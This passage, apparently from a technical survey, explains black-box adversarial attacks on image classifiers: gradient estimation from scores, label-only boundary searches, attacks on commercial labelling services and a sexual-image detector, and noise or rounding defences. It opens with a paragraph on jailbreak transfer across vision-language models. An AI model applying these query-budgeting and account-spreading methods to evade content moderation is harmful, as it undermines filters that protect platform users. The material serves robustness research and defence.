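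Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, do not always transfer. Earlier work found that image jailbreaks optimised on some open vision-language models failed on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested text jailbreaks on 16 models from the same suite and found that they could transfer. It proposes that text is the data these models have in common, while an image acts more like a direct change to a model's internal activations, which each model organises in its own way. The successful attacks on commercial models fit this account if they target something the models share. An image jailbreak has to steer a particular language model into compliance, but a perturbation that makes one picture resemble another only relies on encoders representing the contents of pictures similarly, and any useful encoder has to get those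 contents roughly right.

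## Score-based attacks: estimating the gradient from confidence scores

A score-based attack is a query attack in which the attacker sees the target's confidence scores. The attacker sends an altered image and computes the loss from the confidences returned. Small changes to almost any image change these confidences. If brightening one pixel lowers the confidence in "cat" from 0.9000 to 0.8998, the attacker learns that this change helps, and roughly by how much. With only labels, the attacker would see "cat" both times and learn almost nothing, because the label changes only when the image crosses into another class's region.

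Most score-based attacks use these small differences to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker gets from backpropagation, and then take ordinary gradient steps. Estimating the gradient this way takes many queries, and most of the research has tried to reduce that number.

### One pixel value at a time

Let $g_i$ be the gradient entry for pixel value $i$, let $e_i$ be an image that is one at that value and zero everywhere else, and let $h$ be a small number. A Taylor expansion gives

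$$L(x \pm h e_i) = L(x) \pm h\,g_i + \tfrac{h^2}{2} L''_{ii} \pm \dots$$

where $L''_{ii}$ is the second derivative. Subtracting the minus version from the plus version cancels $L(x)$ and the second-derivative term, which leaves the finite-difference estimate:

$$g_i \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

The error shrinks with $h^2$, but $h$ cannot be arbitrarily small, because the change in the scores then disappears in rounding or noise.

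Estimating the gradient takes two queries per pixel value. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would take about six million. In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so one gradient would have cost over $700.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is named after zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. To avoid computing the full gradient, the attack picks 128 pixel values at each step, uses 256 queries to estimate the gradient for those alone, and changes only them. It also searches a smaller space. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes 299 × 299 pixel images, the attacker optimises a 32 × 32 pixel perturbation and enlarges it to fit. The loss uses the logarithms of the confidences because a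 well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the confidence, and the confidences for the other classes differ only in distant decimal places.

The untargeted attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images. It was limited to 1,500 steps per image, or at most 384,000 queries, fewer than the 536,406 needed to estimate one full gradient at this image size. The attack set no fixed limit on the perturbation's size and instead tried to keep its ℓ2 length small while changing the label. The average length was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for a white-box attack with the same aim, which succeeded on every image.

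Targeted attacks needed far more queries. Chen and colleagues took an image of a bagel that their untargeted attack had failed on and got it classified as a "grand piano" after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries. They had to enlarge the search space in stages, from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 and then to 128 × 128, because the attack failed when they started with the largest space.

Even so, direct estimation had an advantage over the surrogates of the previous section, because the attack did not have to transfer from another model. On CIFAR-10, ZOO's targeted attacks succeeded 96.8% of the time, while attacks through a surrogate trained by Papernot and colleagues' method succeeded at most 11.5% of the time, even though the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

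### Changing every pixel value at once

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used random directions instead of single pixel values. Their method, natural evolution strategies or NES, draws $n$ images of Gaussian noise $u_1, \dots, u_n$, adds each to the picture and subtracts it, and compares the two losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i) \big]\, u_i$$

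Here σ sets the strength of the noise. For small σ, the bracket is close to $2\sigma\, u_i^\top g$, so each noise image enters the sum with a weight that reflects how much it raised the loss. Noise that lowered the loss enters with a negative weight. The average of $u u^\top$ over Gaussian noise is the identity matrix, so the estimate equals the true gradient on average. (In a targeted attack, the confidence in the target class takes the place of $L$.)

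A single gradient estimate is very rough. With $n$ pairs of queries and $d$ pixel values, its cosine similarity to the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/d}$ when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy images per estimate, or 25 pairs, which for Inception v3 gives a cosine of about 0.01, so the estimate is nearly at right angles to the gradient. The attack still works because it takes hundreds of steps. The errors are independent across steps and mostly cancel, while the small components along the gradient add up.

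Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested how accurately an attacker needs to estimate the gradient. They took one gradient-sign step at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, using the correct sign for a random fifth of the pixel values and a random sign for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were correct. The classifier got more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images wrong. In the linear example, a step with that many correct signs produces only a fifth of the worst-case shift in the score.

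Ilyas and colleagues used NES to run targeted attacks on Inception v3 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, with a random target class for each of 1,000 images. The attacks succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. When the researchers hid the scores and adapted the attack to use only labels, the median rose to 2.7 million.

### Using what the attacker already knows

*Prior Convictions* also includes a proof that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Any large improvement therefore has to come from prior knowledge, and the attacker has some:

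- Gradients change slowly during an attack. From one step to the next, the cosine similarity was typically about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess at the next one.
- Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. The attacker can estimate one value for a whole tile of pixels, and tiles of 5 × 5 cut the number of unknowns by a factor of 25.

The resulting attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In each round, it shifts the estimate slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, queries the model once for each version, and moves the estimate towards the version that raised the loss more. The attack is usually called Bandits because the technique comes from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices in which one sees only the result of the option chosen.

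Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared their bandit attack with NES in untargeted attacks on Inception v3, using 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries per image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the bandit attack reduced the failure rate from 22.2% to 4.6% and the average number of queries from 1,735 to 1,117. Under the ℓ2 norm, failures fell from 34.4% to 15.5% and average queries from 2,938 to 1,858.

Averages like these leave out failed attacks, so they make the better attack look worse than it is. A version that reused earlier gradients but did not tile needed 1,781 queries on average under the ℓ∞ norm. That was slightly more than NES, although it failed only about half as often, because its extra successes were on difficult images. On the images where NES also succeeded, this version averaged 1,214 queries, and the version that also tiled averaged 703.

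### Random search over squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, did away with gradient estimates altogether. Their ℓ∞ attack works as follows:

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, changing each stripe by +ε or −ε in each colour channel at random.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and sets the change throughout that square to +ε or −ε, again at random for each channel.
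3. One query shows whether this narrowed the gap between the score of the true class and the highest other score. If it did, the attacker keeps the new square, and otherwise restores what was there before.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, with smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a 224 × 224 image, the squares start at about 50 pixels a side and end at 3. Except in pixels that are already close to black or white, the attack always changes every value by the full amount the budget allows, as a worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation of a linear model would.

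The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer applies small filters to every neighbourhood of the image. A filter responds most strongly when the change fills its whole window, and for a given number of altered pixels, a square contains more complete windows than any other rectangle. In tests on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, 93 with rectangles and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels. Giving each pixel in the square its own random sign raised the average from 73 to 153.

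The striped starting pattern is surprisingly effective on its own. On a third network, VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so at least half of the successful attacks needed only the starting pattern. Suya and colleagues found a success rate of about 35% after one query on Inception v3. The random noise described earlier is nearly harmless because an independent coin toss sets each pixel value, whereas the pixels in a stripe all change together, and convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to such patterns.

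The table shows the method's progress on Inception v3. The figures for Bandits and Square Attack come from tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues on 1,000 images, with a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Goal and budget | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Untargeted, small ℓ2 change, no fixed budget | 88.9% | at most 384,000 |
| NES | Targeted, ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
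| Bandits | Untargeted, ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | 96.6% | average 957 |
| Square Attack | Untargeted, ℓ∞, ε = 0.05 | 99.7% | average 197 |
| Bandits | Untargeted, ℓ2, ε = 5 | 90.2% | average 1,486 |
| Square Attack | Untargeted, ℓ2, ε = 5 | 92.9% | average 1,100 |

Only the Bandits and Square Attack results are directly comparable. ZOO also had to keep the perturbation small, and NES had to reach a particular class out of a thousand, so part of the fall in queries comes from easier goals. The fall is still large enough that more people can afford the attack. Under Clarifai's 2018 pricing, the free allowance would have covered more than ten attacks of 197 queries each.

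Surrogate models can further reduce the number of queries needed. Suya and colleagues first tried a transfer attack using four surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on the images where the transfer failed. The average fell from 2,317 queries to 117, with a 100% success rate in both cases. This combination also beat a published method that used the surrogates' gradients to choose its search directions, which needed 1,242 queries and succeeded 97.7% of the time.

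### When the service returns only some of the scores

The attacks so far assume that the attacker sees the score they need. For an untargeted attack, seeing only the top few scores is nearly as useful as seeing them all, because the true class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds. A targeted attack becomes much harder. If the attacker wants a photograph of skiers labelled "dog", then "dog" is not in the list and no small change to the photograph will put it there, so the attacker has no scores to compare.

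Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from the other end. The attacker begins with a picture of a dog, so that "dog" is on the list from the start, and gradually turns it into the picture of the skiers. Two operations alternate:

- The attacker reduces the distance that the image may have from the photograph of the skiers and clips every pixel value to the new limit.
- The attacker uses NES to estimate which changes raise the score for "dog", and takes a step in that direction.

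"Dog" has to stay on the list at every step. If a step would push it off, the attacker tries a shorter one, and if no step of reasonable length works, the attacker relaxes the limit and then tightens it more slowly. On Inception v3, with only the top class and its score visible, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. It took a median of 49,624 queries, about four times as many as when all the scores were visible.

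They then tried it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service with thousands of possible labels and no public list of them. Each reply contained up to ten labels, with "confidence scores" that did not add up to one. The attack still worked because it needs only a number that rises as the image becomes more dog-like to the model. The final image still looked like the skiers to a person, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

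This is better evidence about deployed systems than the attacks on Amazon's and Google's model-hosting services in the previous section, because Google had trained this classifier on its own data and the attackers knew nothing about how it was trained. But the attack was demonstrated on one image, at a budget of 0.1, about three times 8/255. Although it added a dog to the service's reply, the service still returned "snow", "arctic" and "winter" for the altered image.

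Suya and colleagues later adapted Square Attack to work with partial scores. Their version also started from an image of the target class. With 100,000 queries and only the top score visible, it clearly beat the NES version. However, it usually lost to SignFlip, which uses only labels. At 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues found that even the best label-only attack succeeded only about 20% of the time, whereas attacks that see every score almost always succeed.

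SignFlip's advantage may come from using all of its queries to reduce the distance to the original photograph. The image already has the target label, so the attacker needs to bring it closer to the photograph without losing that label. Queries used to raise the confidence score help with this only indirectly.

### Attacking one's own model as a test

Researchers often run these attacks on models they fully own to check their white-box tests, even though they could compute exact gradients with far less computation. If a black-box attack finds errors that a white-box test missed under the same budget, the white-box test was too weak. Transfer attacks are useful for exposing gradient masking for the same reason.

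Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain why this happens so often in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The true measure of robustness is how a model does on the worst inputs within the budget, which nobody can compute for a large network. Researchers instead measure how the model does against a particular attack, and a defence can improve that number by making the worst inputs harder for the attack to find. Uesato and colleagues call this "obscurity to an adversary". Using attacks built from gradient-free optimisers, they reduced the accuracy of several then-recent defences to nearly zero.

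In the same year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common the problem was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences, all from one leading conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The attacks still used gradients but were adapted to each defence. For example, if a defence processed the image with an operation that had no useful derivative, the attack substituted the derivative of a similar smooth operation.

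Adapting an attack in this way takes skill and time for every new defence. Square Attack needs no such work, and Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on models that were known to mislead PGD. Two of the defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, train a network to keep its raw class scores similar between images or small overall. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

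| Model and budget | PGD, one run | PGD, many restarts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Logit squeezing, MNIST, ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, ℓ2, ε = 2 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, ℓ2, ε = 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |

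A single run of PGD on the logit-squeezing network for MNIST would have given 70.6% robust accuracy, when the true figure was at most 2.6%. PGD could also find most of these errors, but only with 10,000 restarts from random points. The evaluation also used 10,000 PGD restarts on the MNIST network with clean logit pairing, but only 100 on the CIFAR-10 network and on Mądry and colleagues' network.

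The results in the last two rows do not refute a defence, because Mądry and colleagues had trained that network against ℓ∞ perturbations. It held up well within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 used in training, with 88.25% accuracy against Square Attack, run 50 times with up to 20,000 queries per run, and 88.13% against the best white-box attack then known. The close agreement between two such different methods makes the estimate more credible than either result would alone. On a network trained with TRADES, another form of adversarial training, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack.

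Some black-box attacks are poor tests of a defence, so a defender who picks one at random and finds no new errors has learned little. Bandits estimates a gradient from differences in the loss, and those differences are close to zero where a defence has flattened the loss. On the MNIST network at an ℓ2 budget of 2, Bandits left an accuracy of 80.1%, slightly weaker than a single run of PGD. Two other query attacks were weaker still, leaving 87.6% and 95.9%. Square Attack makes large changes and checks only whether the score improved, so a flat or jagged region right around the image affects it much less.

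Square Attack also misses errors, as the CIFAR-10 row shows, which is a reason to combine it with gradient attacks. Croce and Hein did this in 2020 with AutoAttack, now a standard test for robustness to small perturbations. It runs three white-box attacks and Square Attack without manual tuning, and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 published models and gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. Square Attack was the strongest component on all nine MNIST models tested.

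Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect. AutoAttack makes the simplest mistakes easier to catch before publication, but it does not replace an adaptive attack. Its one black-box component, Square Attack, depends on confidence scores, so a defence that distorts the scores can stop it without making the labels any harder to change.

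## Decision-based attacks: searching the boundary with labels alone

A service can shut out score-based attacks by returning only the predicted label. Decision-based attacks, also called hard-label attacks, work anyway.

### From labels to distances

An attacker could still compute a loss from the labels alone, but it would be a step function, with one value where the model outputs "cat" and another where it does not. Its gradient would be zero everywhere except at the boundary between the two regions, where it would be undefined.

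Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the loss with a distance. For a direction $v$, they measured how far the image $x$ has to move before the label changes from the true class $y$:

$$D(v) = \min\Big\{\, r > 0 : C\big(x + r\,\tfrac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}\big) \neq y \Big\}$$

The attack looks for the direction with the smallest $D(v)$, and the adversarial example is the point where that direction meets the boundary. (For a targeted attack, the label has to become the chosen class $y^*$.) A small turn in direction usually changes the distance only a little, even though the label itself jumps. The attacker can also measure the distance from labels alone, by trying points along the line. The methods of the previous section therefore apply again, with $D$ in place of the loss. Cheng and colleagues' attack, OPT, adds Gaussian noise $u$ to the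 direction and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{D(v + \beta u) - D(v)}{\beta}\; u$$

with β = 0.005. It averages 20 such estimates and turns the direction the opposite way, towards shorter distances. This is close to what NES does with scores, except that each value of $D$ takes a whole series of queries instead of one.

Cheng and colleagues proved that if the boundary is smooth and the distances are precise enough, the attack reaches a direction where small turns no longer shorten the distance to the boundary, in a number of steps proportional to the number of pixel values. Another direction may still give a shorter distance. The method also works on models without gradients, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, where it found imperceptible perturbations within 30,000 queries.

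### The search in two dimensions

Suppose an image has only two pixel values. The classifier labels it "cat" when the change to the first value is less than 3 and "dog" otherwise, so the boundary is a vertical line. The attacker doesn't know this, but has found that a change of length 10, at 60° to the horizontal, produces "dog".

A binary search along that direction first queries the midpoint, 5, and gets "cat". It then queries 7.5 ("dog"), 6.25 ("dog") and 5.625 ("cat"). After ten queries, the attacker knows that the label changes between 5.996 and 6.006. The true distance is 3/cos 60° = 6.

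The attacker now tries turning 10° each way. The distance is 4.67 at 50° and 8.77 at 70°. Measuring both takes about twenty more queries and shows which way to turn and how quickly the distance falls.

The attacker can learn the first of these with two queries, keeping the length at 6 and asking for the label in each new direction. At 50° the first value changes by 3.86 and the label is "dog", so the boundary is less than 6 away. At 70° the value changes by only 2.05 and the label is "cat", which means the boundary is more than 6 away. Repeated turns lead to 0°, where the boundary is 3 away, the shortest possible distance.

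In a real image, the attacker has far more directions to choose from than left and right. As with NES, a random change of direction is almost at right angles to the best one, so the attacker has to combine many random changes. The attacks differ mainly in whether they measure each new distance or only check it with one query.

### Five attacks on one plan

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe a procedure that most decision-based attacks share. In each round, the attack finds the boundary along the current direction, looks for a better direction, and decides how far to turn towards it.

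The **Boundary Attack**, from 2017, was the first decision-based attack. It starts from an image of another class and moves along the boundary towards the original. In each round, it proposes a small random move and uses one query to check whether the move brings it closer while keeping the wrong label. If not, it discards the move. It uses a few more queries around the current point to find how near the boundary is, but never combines the answers into a gradient.

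**OPT** spends 98% of its queries on measuring distances. It measures one distance for each random direction in its gradient estimate, and more to choose the step size. It doubles the step size as long as the distance keeps falling.

**Sign-OPT** replaces the measured distances in the gradient estimate with single checks. For each random direction $r_i$, one query shows whether the boundary has come closer ($z_i = +1$) or not ($z_i = -1$), and the attack moves along

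$$\delta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, r_i$$

Each term is less informative than in OPT, but the attacker can compute many more of them with the same number of queries. **HopSkipJump** uses the same formula but adds the random changes to the current point on the boundary instead of to the direction. It starts with a large step and halves it until the model gives a wrong label.

**RayS** is built for the ℓ∞ norm. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, so the direction is a list of plus and minus signs. The attack flips all the signs in one region of the image and uses one query to check whether the boundary is closer in the new direction. It runs a binary search for the new distance only if the boundary is closer.

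Debenedetti and colleagues ran all five against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach a median perturbation of the stated size. The last column shows how many queries the model assigned to the original class.

| Norm and size | Attack | All queries | Queries labelled as the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 10 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
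| ℓ2, 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| ℓ2, 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| ℓ2, 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

An ℓ2 distance of 10, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, changes each value by about 6.6 levels out of 255, so the two targets are of similar size. Single checks use queries more efficiently here, since HopSkipJump needs less than a fifth as many as OPT. RayS does even better under its own norm because, like Square Attack, it considers only perturbations that change every value by the full amount. Because of this restriction, RayS fails to find very small perturbations, and HopSkipJump overtakes it when queries are plentiful.

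The original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably. The 4,555 in the table is the median number of queries for a fairly large perturbation. The ranking may also depend on how long the attacks run. In Cheng and colleagues' own tests on a ResNet-50, OPT reached an average ℓ2 distance of 4.7 after about 127,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack reached 6.0 after about 123,000, which reverses their order in the table.

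### What a query costs

Counting all queries equally makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each. But on a social media platform that filters pornography, a few images flagged as pornographic can get an account suspended, while thousands of holiday photographs attract no attention.

Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the target assigns it to the class that the attacker is trying to evade. Only the model's answer matters. A photograph of a puppy that the filter takes for pornography is a flagged query, while a successful adversarial example is by definition unflagged. The attacker's cost is then

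$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a flagged one.

ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so the experiment treated each image's original class as the one to evade. As the table shows, at least half of every attack's queries were flagged. Suppose each query costs a tenth of a cent and each flag costs a further dollar. The 3,591 queries of HopSkipJump under the ℓ∞ norm would cost 3.59 dollars in basic charges and 1,789 dollars in flags. RayS would cost 33 cents in basic charges and 244 dollars in flags. Flags account for nearly all of the cost of both attacks, whereas most earlier work tried to reduce the total number of queries.

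Facebook's published rules blocked an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for thirty days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photographs in a single album. Twitter's allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these rules, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flagged query sets an attacker back roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. They call this an educated guess, because platforms reveal little about their filters.

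### Fewer flags, more queries

The title of their paper refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. A broken egg stands for an attacker's query that gets flagged. Someone with a single egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, because the first break ends the search.

In the two-dimensional example, five of the ten queries in the binary search were labelled "cat", so an attacker trying to evade "cat" collected five flags. The attacker could instead start at 10, where the label is "dog", and move inwards in steps of 0.01, which takes 400 unflagged queries and then one flagged query at 5.99. An attacker who can tolerate two flags can move in steps of 0.3 until the first flag, go back one step, and continue in steps of 0.01 until the second. This takes 23 unflagged queries.

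Debenedetti and colleagues put such searches into the existing attacks. OPT gained most because it measures many distances. Its flagged queries fell from 4,975 to 686, fewer than the original HopSkipJump's 953, although OPT uses the most queries in total of any attack in the table. Single checks offer no such saving, because near a flat stretch of boundary about half of all random changes land on the flagged side. An attacker could avoid those changes only by knowing the shape of the boundary, which the checks are meant to reveal. The researchers therefore used OPT's distance measurements in their version of HopSkipJump.

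Across attacks and datasets, the changes reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. In exchange, RayS needed a few times as many unflagged queries, and the ℓ2 attacks needed hundreds of times as many, in one case over a thousand, which Debenedetti and colleagues consider probably impractical. One version of RayS, however, reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.77 and unflagged queries by 8%. It searched in coarse and then fine steps, and stopped early once the distance had fallen by a tenth, often before any query was flagged.

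They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier of this kind had labelled as unsafe with high confidence. RayS needed 225 queries to reach a median ℓ∞ change of 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. At seven violations per account, RayS would require 25 accounts and the modified version 12. The perturbations were four times the size of those in the ImageNet test and clearly noticeable, though a person could still see what the pictures showed.

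The detector was probably harder to evade because it accepts only ordinary image files, whose values come in 256 levels. RayS progresses by detecting when flipping a region brings the boundary slightly closer, and it cannot detect an improvement smaller than one level. Laboratory attacks often measure distances far more finely than any image file can represent, so their query counts may be too low for real services.

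### When unflagged queries cost something too

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that these attacks give no weight to unflagged queries. They calculate that the modified HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. On X (formerly Twitter), an attacker would need ten accounts for the hundred flagged queries if each account were banned at its tenth violation. With a limit of 2,400 posts a day per account, the million unflagged queries would require about 400 more accounts if the attacker opened a new one whenever the last reached its daily limit. Spreading those queries over the original ten accounts would instead take about six weeks.

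Their own method takes as input a ratio $c$, the number of unflagged queries that one flagged query counts for. Each query in the boundary search divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 : c, with the short part on the unflagged side. At $c = 1$ this is binary search, and as $c$ grows it approaches the one-egg search. With $c = 9$, the first query in the two-dimensional example would be at 9 instead of 5. At $c = 1{,}000$, the weighted query total for ordinary binary search was about 2.5 times the total for this method.

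They also found a way to make each check less likely to be flagged, which Debenedetti and colleagues had thought hard. HopSkipJump adds its random changes to a point on the boundary, where half of them get flagged. Salmani and colleagues first move that point a little way into the unflagged region. If 90% of the checks then come back unflagged, each flagged one is more informative, and the gradient estimate gives it nine times the weight of an unflagged one.

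At price ratios of 100 and 1,000, moving the point reduced the perturbation found for the same total cost by about 40%. At ratios of 2 and 5, most gains were small. The new attacks also beat the modified HopSkipJump when only flagged queries counted, which is the case Debenedetti and colleagues had designed it for. Salmani and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers and CLIP, not a moderation service, and their method assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around the current point. Still, their results weaken the earlier conclusion that ℓ2 attacks are too expensive for real systems.

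### A 2026 attack on commercial services

Most of these attacks begin from a poor starting point and use many queries to make up for it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, focus on the starting point. RayS begins by brightening every pixel equally, and on a ResNet-50 the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary in that direction was 0.518, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack, DPAttack, starts in a direction that reduced this distance to 0.078 without any queries.

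DPAttack divides the image into small blocks, as JPEG compression does, and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. Classifiers tended to be most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in ordinary photographs. The attack therefore generates random noise with the same mixture of patterns as the image, and keeps only the sign of the noise at each pixel value.

DPAttack then refines the signs much as RayS does, but it flips whole runs of neighbouring values that share a sign, whereas RayS divides the image into equal parts regardless of content. Flipping runs leaves 6,000 to 20,000 units to search on ImageNet, depending on the block size, instead of about 150,000 separate values.

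The better start helps most when queries are limited. With a limit of 50 queries and ε = 0.05, DPAttack fooled the ResNet-50 on 55% of 200 images, compared with 22.5% for ADBA, a 2025 attack that improves on RayS by comparing directions in pairs. With 1,000 queries, the rates were 97.5% and 93.5%.

Liu and colleagues tested both attacks on four commercial image-labelling services. The table gives untargeted success rates, using the version of DPAttack that chooses a block size for each image.

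| Service | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | DPAttack, ε = 0.05 | ADBA, ε = 0.1 | DPAttack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 56% | 97% |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 80% | 99% |

The successful attacks took about 20 queries on average at the smaller budget and 16 at the larger one, few enough for anyone to afford. But the goal was easy, because an attack only had to change the top label, and a service with thousands of labels has many wrong labels close to the right one. RayS needed 225 queries and a larger perturbation against the detector of sexual images, where the attacker had to move the image out of one broad category.

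DPAttack did much worse against a WideResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031. With up to 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 27% of images at ε = 0.03, just inside the training budget. At ε = 0.05 it succeeded on 48.5%, about half its rate on the ordinary ResNet-50, and at ε = 0.1 on 86.5%. Its better start hardly helped here, since ADBA reached 45% at ε = 0.05 and the 3.5-point gap could easily be chance on 200 images.

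### What hiding the scores protects

Targeted attacks need many more queries when the attacker sees only labels instead of scores. On Inception v3, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed over 200 times as many. Liu and colleagues say DPAttack is also weak at targeted attacks, because its starting noise contains nothing that would steer the image towards a chosen class.

Hiding the scores hinders untargeted attacks much less. On a ResNet-50, DPAttack averaged 131 queries using only labels, with a limit of 1,000, while Square Attack averaged 73 using scores. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that hiding the scores no longer increases the number of queries by orders of magnitude. Hiding them gives a content filter little protection, because an attacker trying to get past it will accept any label that the filter lets through.

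Scores may help an attacker even less when flagged queries carry a heavy penalty. Debenedetti and colleagues note that a score-based attack usually starts from the original image and gradually lowers the confidence in its class, so nearly every query before the last is flagged. An attack that starts on the other side of the boundary can avoid most of those flags without seeing any scores. Suspending accounts is therefore likely to deter attackers of a moderation system more than hiding confidences, at least while new accounts are hard to get.

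Hiding the scores doesn't change the model's errors, and it has no effect on a transfer attack that doesn't query the target. Adversarial training did change the errors, since DPAttack had the same kind of output to work with from both networks and succeeded about half as often on the adversarially trained one. Decision-based attacks also help defenders, because they can find the errors that remain when a defence only distorts its scores.

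## Defences that alter answers or watch queries

To carry out a query attack, an attacker needs to submit many slightly different versions of the same image and learn from the target's answers whether each change helped. A service can alter its answers to mislead the attacker, or it can record past queries and stop answering when a new query looks like the next step of an attack.

These defences make a model's errors harder to find without making the model itself more robust, whereas adversarial training tries to remove the errors. The results below therefore hold only for particular attacks with a limited number of queries, and they do not indicate how the model would perform against an attacker who has its parameters.

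### Rounding and random noise

The simplest alteration is to return fewer decimals. With two decimals, the attacker in the earlier example would see a confidence of 0.90 both before and after brightening the pixel and learn nothing. But rounding wouldn't hide the effect of a stronger change that lowers the confidence to 0.88. Rounding should therefore hinder the tiny changes of ZOO more than the large ones of Square Attack.

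A service can also add random noise to the image before classifying it, to the features inside the network, or to the scores. The attacker then can't tell whether a score fell because of the change or because of the noise. Averaging weakens this protection. If the noise in each answer is independent and has standard deviation $s$, the average of $n$ answers to the same query has standard deviation

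$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose $s$ is 0.01 and a change to the image really lowers the confidence by 0.002. An attacker who queries each version once will see the confidence move the wrong way 44% of the time, little better than guessing. Querying each version 200 times and comparing the averages reduces the error rate to about 2%, but takes 400 queries instead of two. Noise never makes an attack impossible, but it can greatly increase the number of queries needed, and doubling the noise would quadruple that number.

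Adding noise to the image also lowers accuracy. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that an ordinary WideResNet-50 classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries per image. Without a defence, the network classified 1.6% correctly after the attack. With input noise at a level of 0.02, it classified 53.3% correctly, but it also misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered photographs. The attack did not average repeated answers, and 2,500 queries would not have allowed much averaging, so noise is a real obstacle to an attacker limited to so few queries.

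### Score curves that mislead the search

A service can also change the scores according to a fixed rule instead of adding noise. Most score-based attacks try to shrink the margin, the gap between the highest score and the next highest, and succeed when it falls below zero. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, divides the range of possible margins into intervals and reverses the direction within each. With intervals of length 6, it reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and one of 4 as 2. An attacker who shrinks the true margin therefore sees the reported margin grow and discards the change.

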